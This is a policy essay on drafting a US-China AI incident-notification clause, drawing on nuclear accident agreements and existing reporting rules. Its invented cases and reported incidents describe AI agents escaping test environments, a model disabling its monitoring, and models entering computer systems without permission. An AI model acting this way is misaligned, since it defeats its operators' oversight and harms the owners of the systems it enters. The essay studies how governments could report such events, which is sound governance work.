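The obvious shortcut is to borrow an existing definition. The main candidates come from the EU, California, China and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The EU row combines the AI Act's definition with the deadlines in the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models. China's row covers its general cybersecurity incident rules, which have been in force since November 2025 and apply to AI systems only as part of a network.

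| Source | Harm | Cause | Near misses | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | An AI system, directly or indirectly. The code adds serious security breaches, including theft of weights. | No duty to report | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest |
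| California's SB 53 | Death or injury; harm from a "catastrophic risk" (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) | Loss of control, theft of or tampering with weights, or a catastrophic risk that comes true | Only if a model deceives its developer outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| OECD | Much like the EU's list, plus harm to communities | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system | A separate category, "hazard" | None, since these are only definitions |
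| China's cybersecurity rules | Graded by effect, for example a leak of over 1 million people's data or direct losses above 5 million yuan | Attacks, human error, flaws, faults or natural disasters | No duty to report | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators |

If each government passed on only what it collects under its own rules, the two sides would send very different warnings. A Chinese network operator normally has four hours to report, while a Californian developer has 15 days. The Californian report also goes to a state emergency office instead of the federal government. Under California's SB 53, a developer does not have to report stolen weights unless someone is hurt as a result, whereas the EU code calls for a report within five days.

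All four were written for other purposes. A breach of EU fundamental-rights law may be serious, but it doesn't call for an urgent warning to Beijing. It is simpler for rivals to list the few events that either side would urgently want to know about.

### What the nuclear agreements required

Two older agreements did this for nuclear accidents. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. It requires each country to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation. It also requires notice when a missile warning system detects unidentified objects or shows signs of interference. Both duties apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, so each government can exempt an event by judging the risk to be low. A separate provision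 requires advance notice of missile launches that go beyond the launching country's territory toward the other country.

The two governments did not always use it after false alarms. In November 1979 a training program made American computers show a massive Soviet attack. Washington did not warn Moscow, and Brezhnev complained to President Jimmy Carter after the news came out. American officials could have argued that no notice was due because the warning system had not detected any object. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that did not exist. The Soviet Union kept this secret for the rest of the Cold War. Governments prefer not to disclose false alarms because they reveal weaknesses.

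The other agreement followed the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days after the explosion, before Moscow had announced anything. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident that releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another state's safety. The notice must include the time, the place, the assumed cause and the protective measures. The convention also requires contact points that are available at all times. Accidents with nuclear weapons are exempt, although a state may report them voluntarily and the five recognized nuclear powers have said they will.

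A week after the signing ceremony, a fire broke out on the Soviet missile submarine K-219 in the Atlantic, and this time the Soviet government promptly informed the United States. In 2017, however, stations across Europe measured a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that no government had reported. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear site, but Russia denied having had an accident. The amounts were too small to endanger anyone in Europe, so even a government that admitted the release could have argued that it didn't matter for another state's safety.

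In 2008, when Slovenia alerted its neighbors to a coolant leak at its Krško power plant, it mistakenly sent its first message to Austria on a form marked as an exercise. To help prevent similar mistakes, messages that test an AI channel should look different from real ones.

### Building the clause

The first version restates the September promise:

> The two sides will establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

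Both governments keep this promise as soon as a line works, even if nobody ever calls. The second version therefore adds a duty to use it:

> Each side will notify the other of any serious AI incident.

Now everything depends on "serious" and "incident". A broad reading could swamp the channel. Huxiu cites a British research group, CLTR, that recorded 306 cases of AI systems slipping out of control in July 2026 alone, or about ten a day. A narrow reading could produce no warnings at all. The third version replaces the label with events:

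> Each side will notify the other if an AI system on its territory enters computers without permission, if someone steals a model, if an AI system causes serious harm on the other side's territory, or if a military AI error could look like an attack.

This also avoids having to agree on a Chinese equivalent of "safety incident". But a government could still send the notice a month later, or send it to an office that is closed for the weekend. The fourth version adds two sentences:

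> Each side will keep a contact office open at all hours. It will send a notice as soon as it can, and no later than 24 hours after the office learns of the event.

The nuclear agreements use "immediately" and "forthwith", which discourage waiting but set no fixed deadline for a notice. The fourth version both discourages waiting and sets a deadline.

An office can report only what it knows, so developers have to inform it. This is the hardest part for Washington, because Trump opposes strong regulation and no federal law appears to require such reports within a day. The companies might agree to send them voluntarily. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for fast, shared incident reporting at the UN Security Council. The administration may also find a direct exchange between two governments easier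 to accept than a system run by an international agency. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

The final version also specifies what a notice contains, what it may omit and what happens next. It is an illustration, and no government has proposed it.

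> 1. Each side will keep a contact office open at all hours and ensure that developers on its territory report the events in paragraph 2 to the office within 24 hours after discovering them. Test messages will begin with the word "TEST" in both languages.
>
> 2. Each side will notify the other as soon as it can, and no later than 24 hours after its office learns of any of these events:
>
> (a) A covered model developed or run on its territory has entered a computer system without permission, and either that system is on the other side's territory or the operator cannot confirm that it has stopped the model.
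>
> (b) Someone has copied a covered model's weights from a developer on its territory without the owner's permission.
>
> (c) An AI system developed or run on its territory has contributed substantially to serious harm on the other side's territory, or the notifying side estimates a more than 20 percent chance that it will.
>
> (d) An AI system's error has led its armed forces to do something that the other side could observe and mistake for the start of an attack.
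>
> 3. "Covered model" has the meaning in Annex A. "Serious harm" means at least ten deaths, damage above $100 million, or the loss of electricity, water or communications for at least 100,000 people for more than six hours.
>
> 4. The notice will state what happened and when, whether it is still happening, which systems are at risk, how to recognize and stop the danger, and what the notifying side has done. If some of this is unknown, the notifying side will send the rest without waiting. It will send an update every 24 hours until the event is over.
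>
> 5. The notice may leave out weights, source code and company names. The notifying side may delay a notice under 2(b) by up to 14 days if the notice would help the thief. Neither side has to give notice of an act that a government ordered, or of a test in which the model never left computers that its operator had permission to use.
>
> 6. A side does not admit fault or legal responsibility by sending a notice. The other side will confirm receipt within two hours. It may use the notice to protect people and computers, but will not publish it without consent.
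>
> 7. Either side may ask whether an event it has detected involves an AI system on the other's territory. The other will answer within 12 hours, even if it does not yet know.
>
> 8. If one side believes that the other has failed to send a notice, the commission will meet within five days.
>
> 9. Annex B is part of this text. Its entries are examples, and paragraph 2 decides any case that is not among them.

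| Annex B: event | Notice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A covered model breaks into a server in a third country. Its operator stops it within an hour, and complete logs confirm this. | No | The model did not reach the other side and is no longer running. |
| The same happens, but some of the logs are missing. | Yes | The operator can't confirm that it has stopped the model. |
| An employee sells a covered model's weights to an unknown buyer. | Yes | Someone copied the weights without permission. |
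| A company trains its own model on another model's answers. | No | Nobody copied any weights. |
| Criminals use a model to write the program that cuts off power to 200,000 people for a day. | Yes | The model wrote the main tool. |
| Criminals use a model only to translate a ransom demand. | No | The translation did not contribute substantially to the harm. |
| An AI system on a warship mistakenly locks a weapon's radar on the other side's aircraft. | Yes | The crew could take it for the start of an attack. |

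Notice must arrive within 48 hours of a developer discovering the event, unless the event is a theft that the government keeps quiet for longer. This may be too slow for a model spreading through the internet, but a shorter limit would produce more false alarms, because engineers often need a day to find out what happened.

The draft exempts acts that a government ordered because neither side will announce its own spying. This is less dangerous than it looks, because a country has to admit that it ordered an act to use the exemption. If a model from one country attacks a power grid in the other and the first country does not report it, that country can hardly excuse its silence by saying that it ordered the attack.

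Paragraph 7 covers events like the ruthenium cloud, where the affected country notices something first. It builds on the 1971 agreement, which lets each side request information about unexplained nuclear incidents but doesn't require an answer.

The entry on training with another model's answers covers distillation. According to Huxiu, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models in September. Without this entry, Washington could call each case theft, and the channel would become another place to argue about distillation.

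### Five cases

In these invented cases, an official on Side A has to decide whether to notify Side B.

1. An agent built on a covered model escapes its test environment on Side A's territory and gets into a university's computers on Side B's. Engineers stop it after 40 minutes.
2. An employee of a developer on Side A's territory copies a covered model's weights and disappears. Investigators suspect Side B's intelligence service.
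3. During a test on sealed computers, a covered model finds a way to switch off its monitoring and reach the internet. Engineers fix the flaw before the model uses it.
4. A criminal group uses a model from Side A to find weaknesses in hospital software, then writes the attack itself. Fourteen patients die on Side B's territory.
5. An AI system wrongly tells Side A's navy that one of Side B's cargo ships is carrying weapons. Helicopters take off to board the ship, then turn back before they reach it.

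The first version does not require anyone to send anything, so two fair readers could disagree about whether the channel is meant for the case, as the middle column shows.

| Case | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Escaped agent | It is an incident because the agent broke into a foreign computer, or it is a minor mishap because nobody was hurt. | Notify under 2(a). |
| 2. Stolen model | It is an AI incident, or it is an ordinary crime. | Notify under 2(b), but perhaps only after 14 days. |
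| 3. Near miss | It is a warning sign worth sharing, or it is a test that worked. | No notice. |
| 4. Criminal misuse | It is an incident because a model helped to kill people, or it is not one because the model worked normally. | Unclear, because finding the weaknesses may or may not be a substantial contribution. |
| 5. Military error | Military systems are included because nobody excluded them, or they are excluded because the AI talks belong to the trade consultations. | Unclear, because it depends on what Side B could see. |

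The final text makes clear whether an escaped agent requires a notice. Similar incidents have already happened. OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and in June one of its models entered parts of an Australian government statistics service that were not open to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes. The Australian case would not require a notice to China if OpenAI could confirm that it had stopped the model. The clause also would not help Australia, because it is between two other countries.

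The near miss has a clear answer too, but some readers will disagree with it because Side B's developers may have the same flaw in their own test computers. 玉渊谭天 argues that without notices there is no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. Yet a duty to report near misses would require developers to reveal unreleased models to a rival, and they might then look less hard for problems. The two governments could instead exchange such findings in their regular talks, leaving out details of the model. Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested starting cooperation with limited technical information of this kind.

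The weak point in the provision on stolen models is the permission to delay notice. A government that suspects the other side of the theft will almost always conclude that a notice would help the thief. The provision at least limits the delay to 14 days. Without permission to delay, the United States would probably refuse to include theft at all.

In the criminal case, finding the weaknesses falls between two kinds of help the annex covers, writing the main tool and translating a letter. Asking whether the attack would have failed without the model doesn't help much, because nobody knows what the criminals could have done alone. The drafters could add this case to the annex, but that would settle only one of many kinds of help. They could also tell officials to send a notice when in doubt, since an unnecessary one does little harm and isn't an admission of fault.

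The military case resembles a reported incident. According to Huxiu, citing CNN, American special operations analysts used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off when a senior analyst reread the report and the military canceled the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

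Under paragraph 2(d), American officials could say that the Chinese crew saw nothing, while Chinese officials could say that any radar operator could have seen the aircraft. A notice would also reveal that the United States was watching the ship and how close it came to boarding. The two militaries might handle such cases better on their own line. Wu reported that the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. But the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 suggest that a government that catches its own mistake in time will usually say nothing, whichever line it could use.
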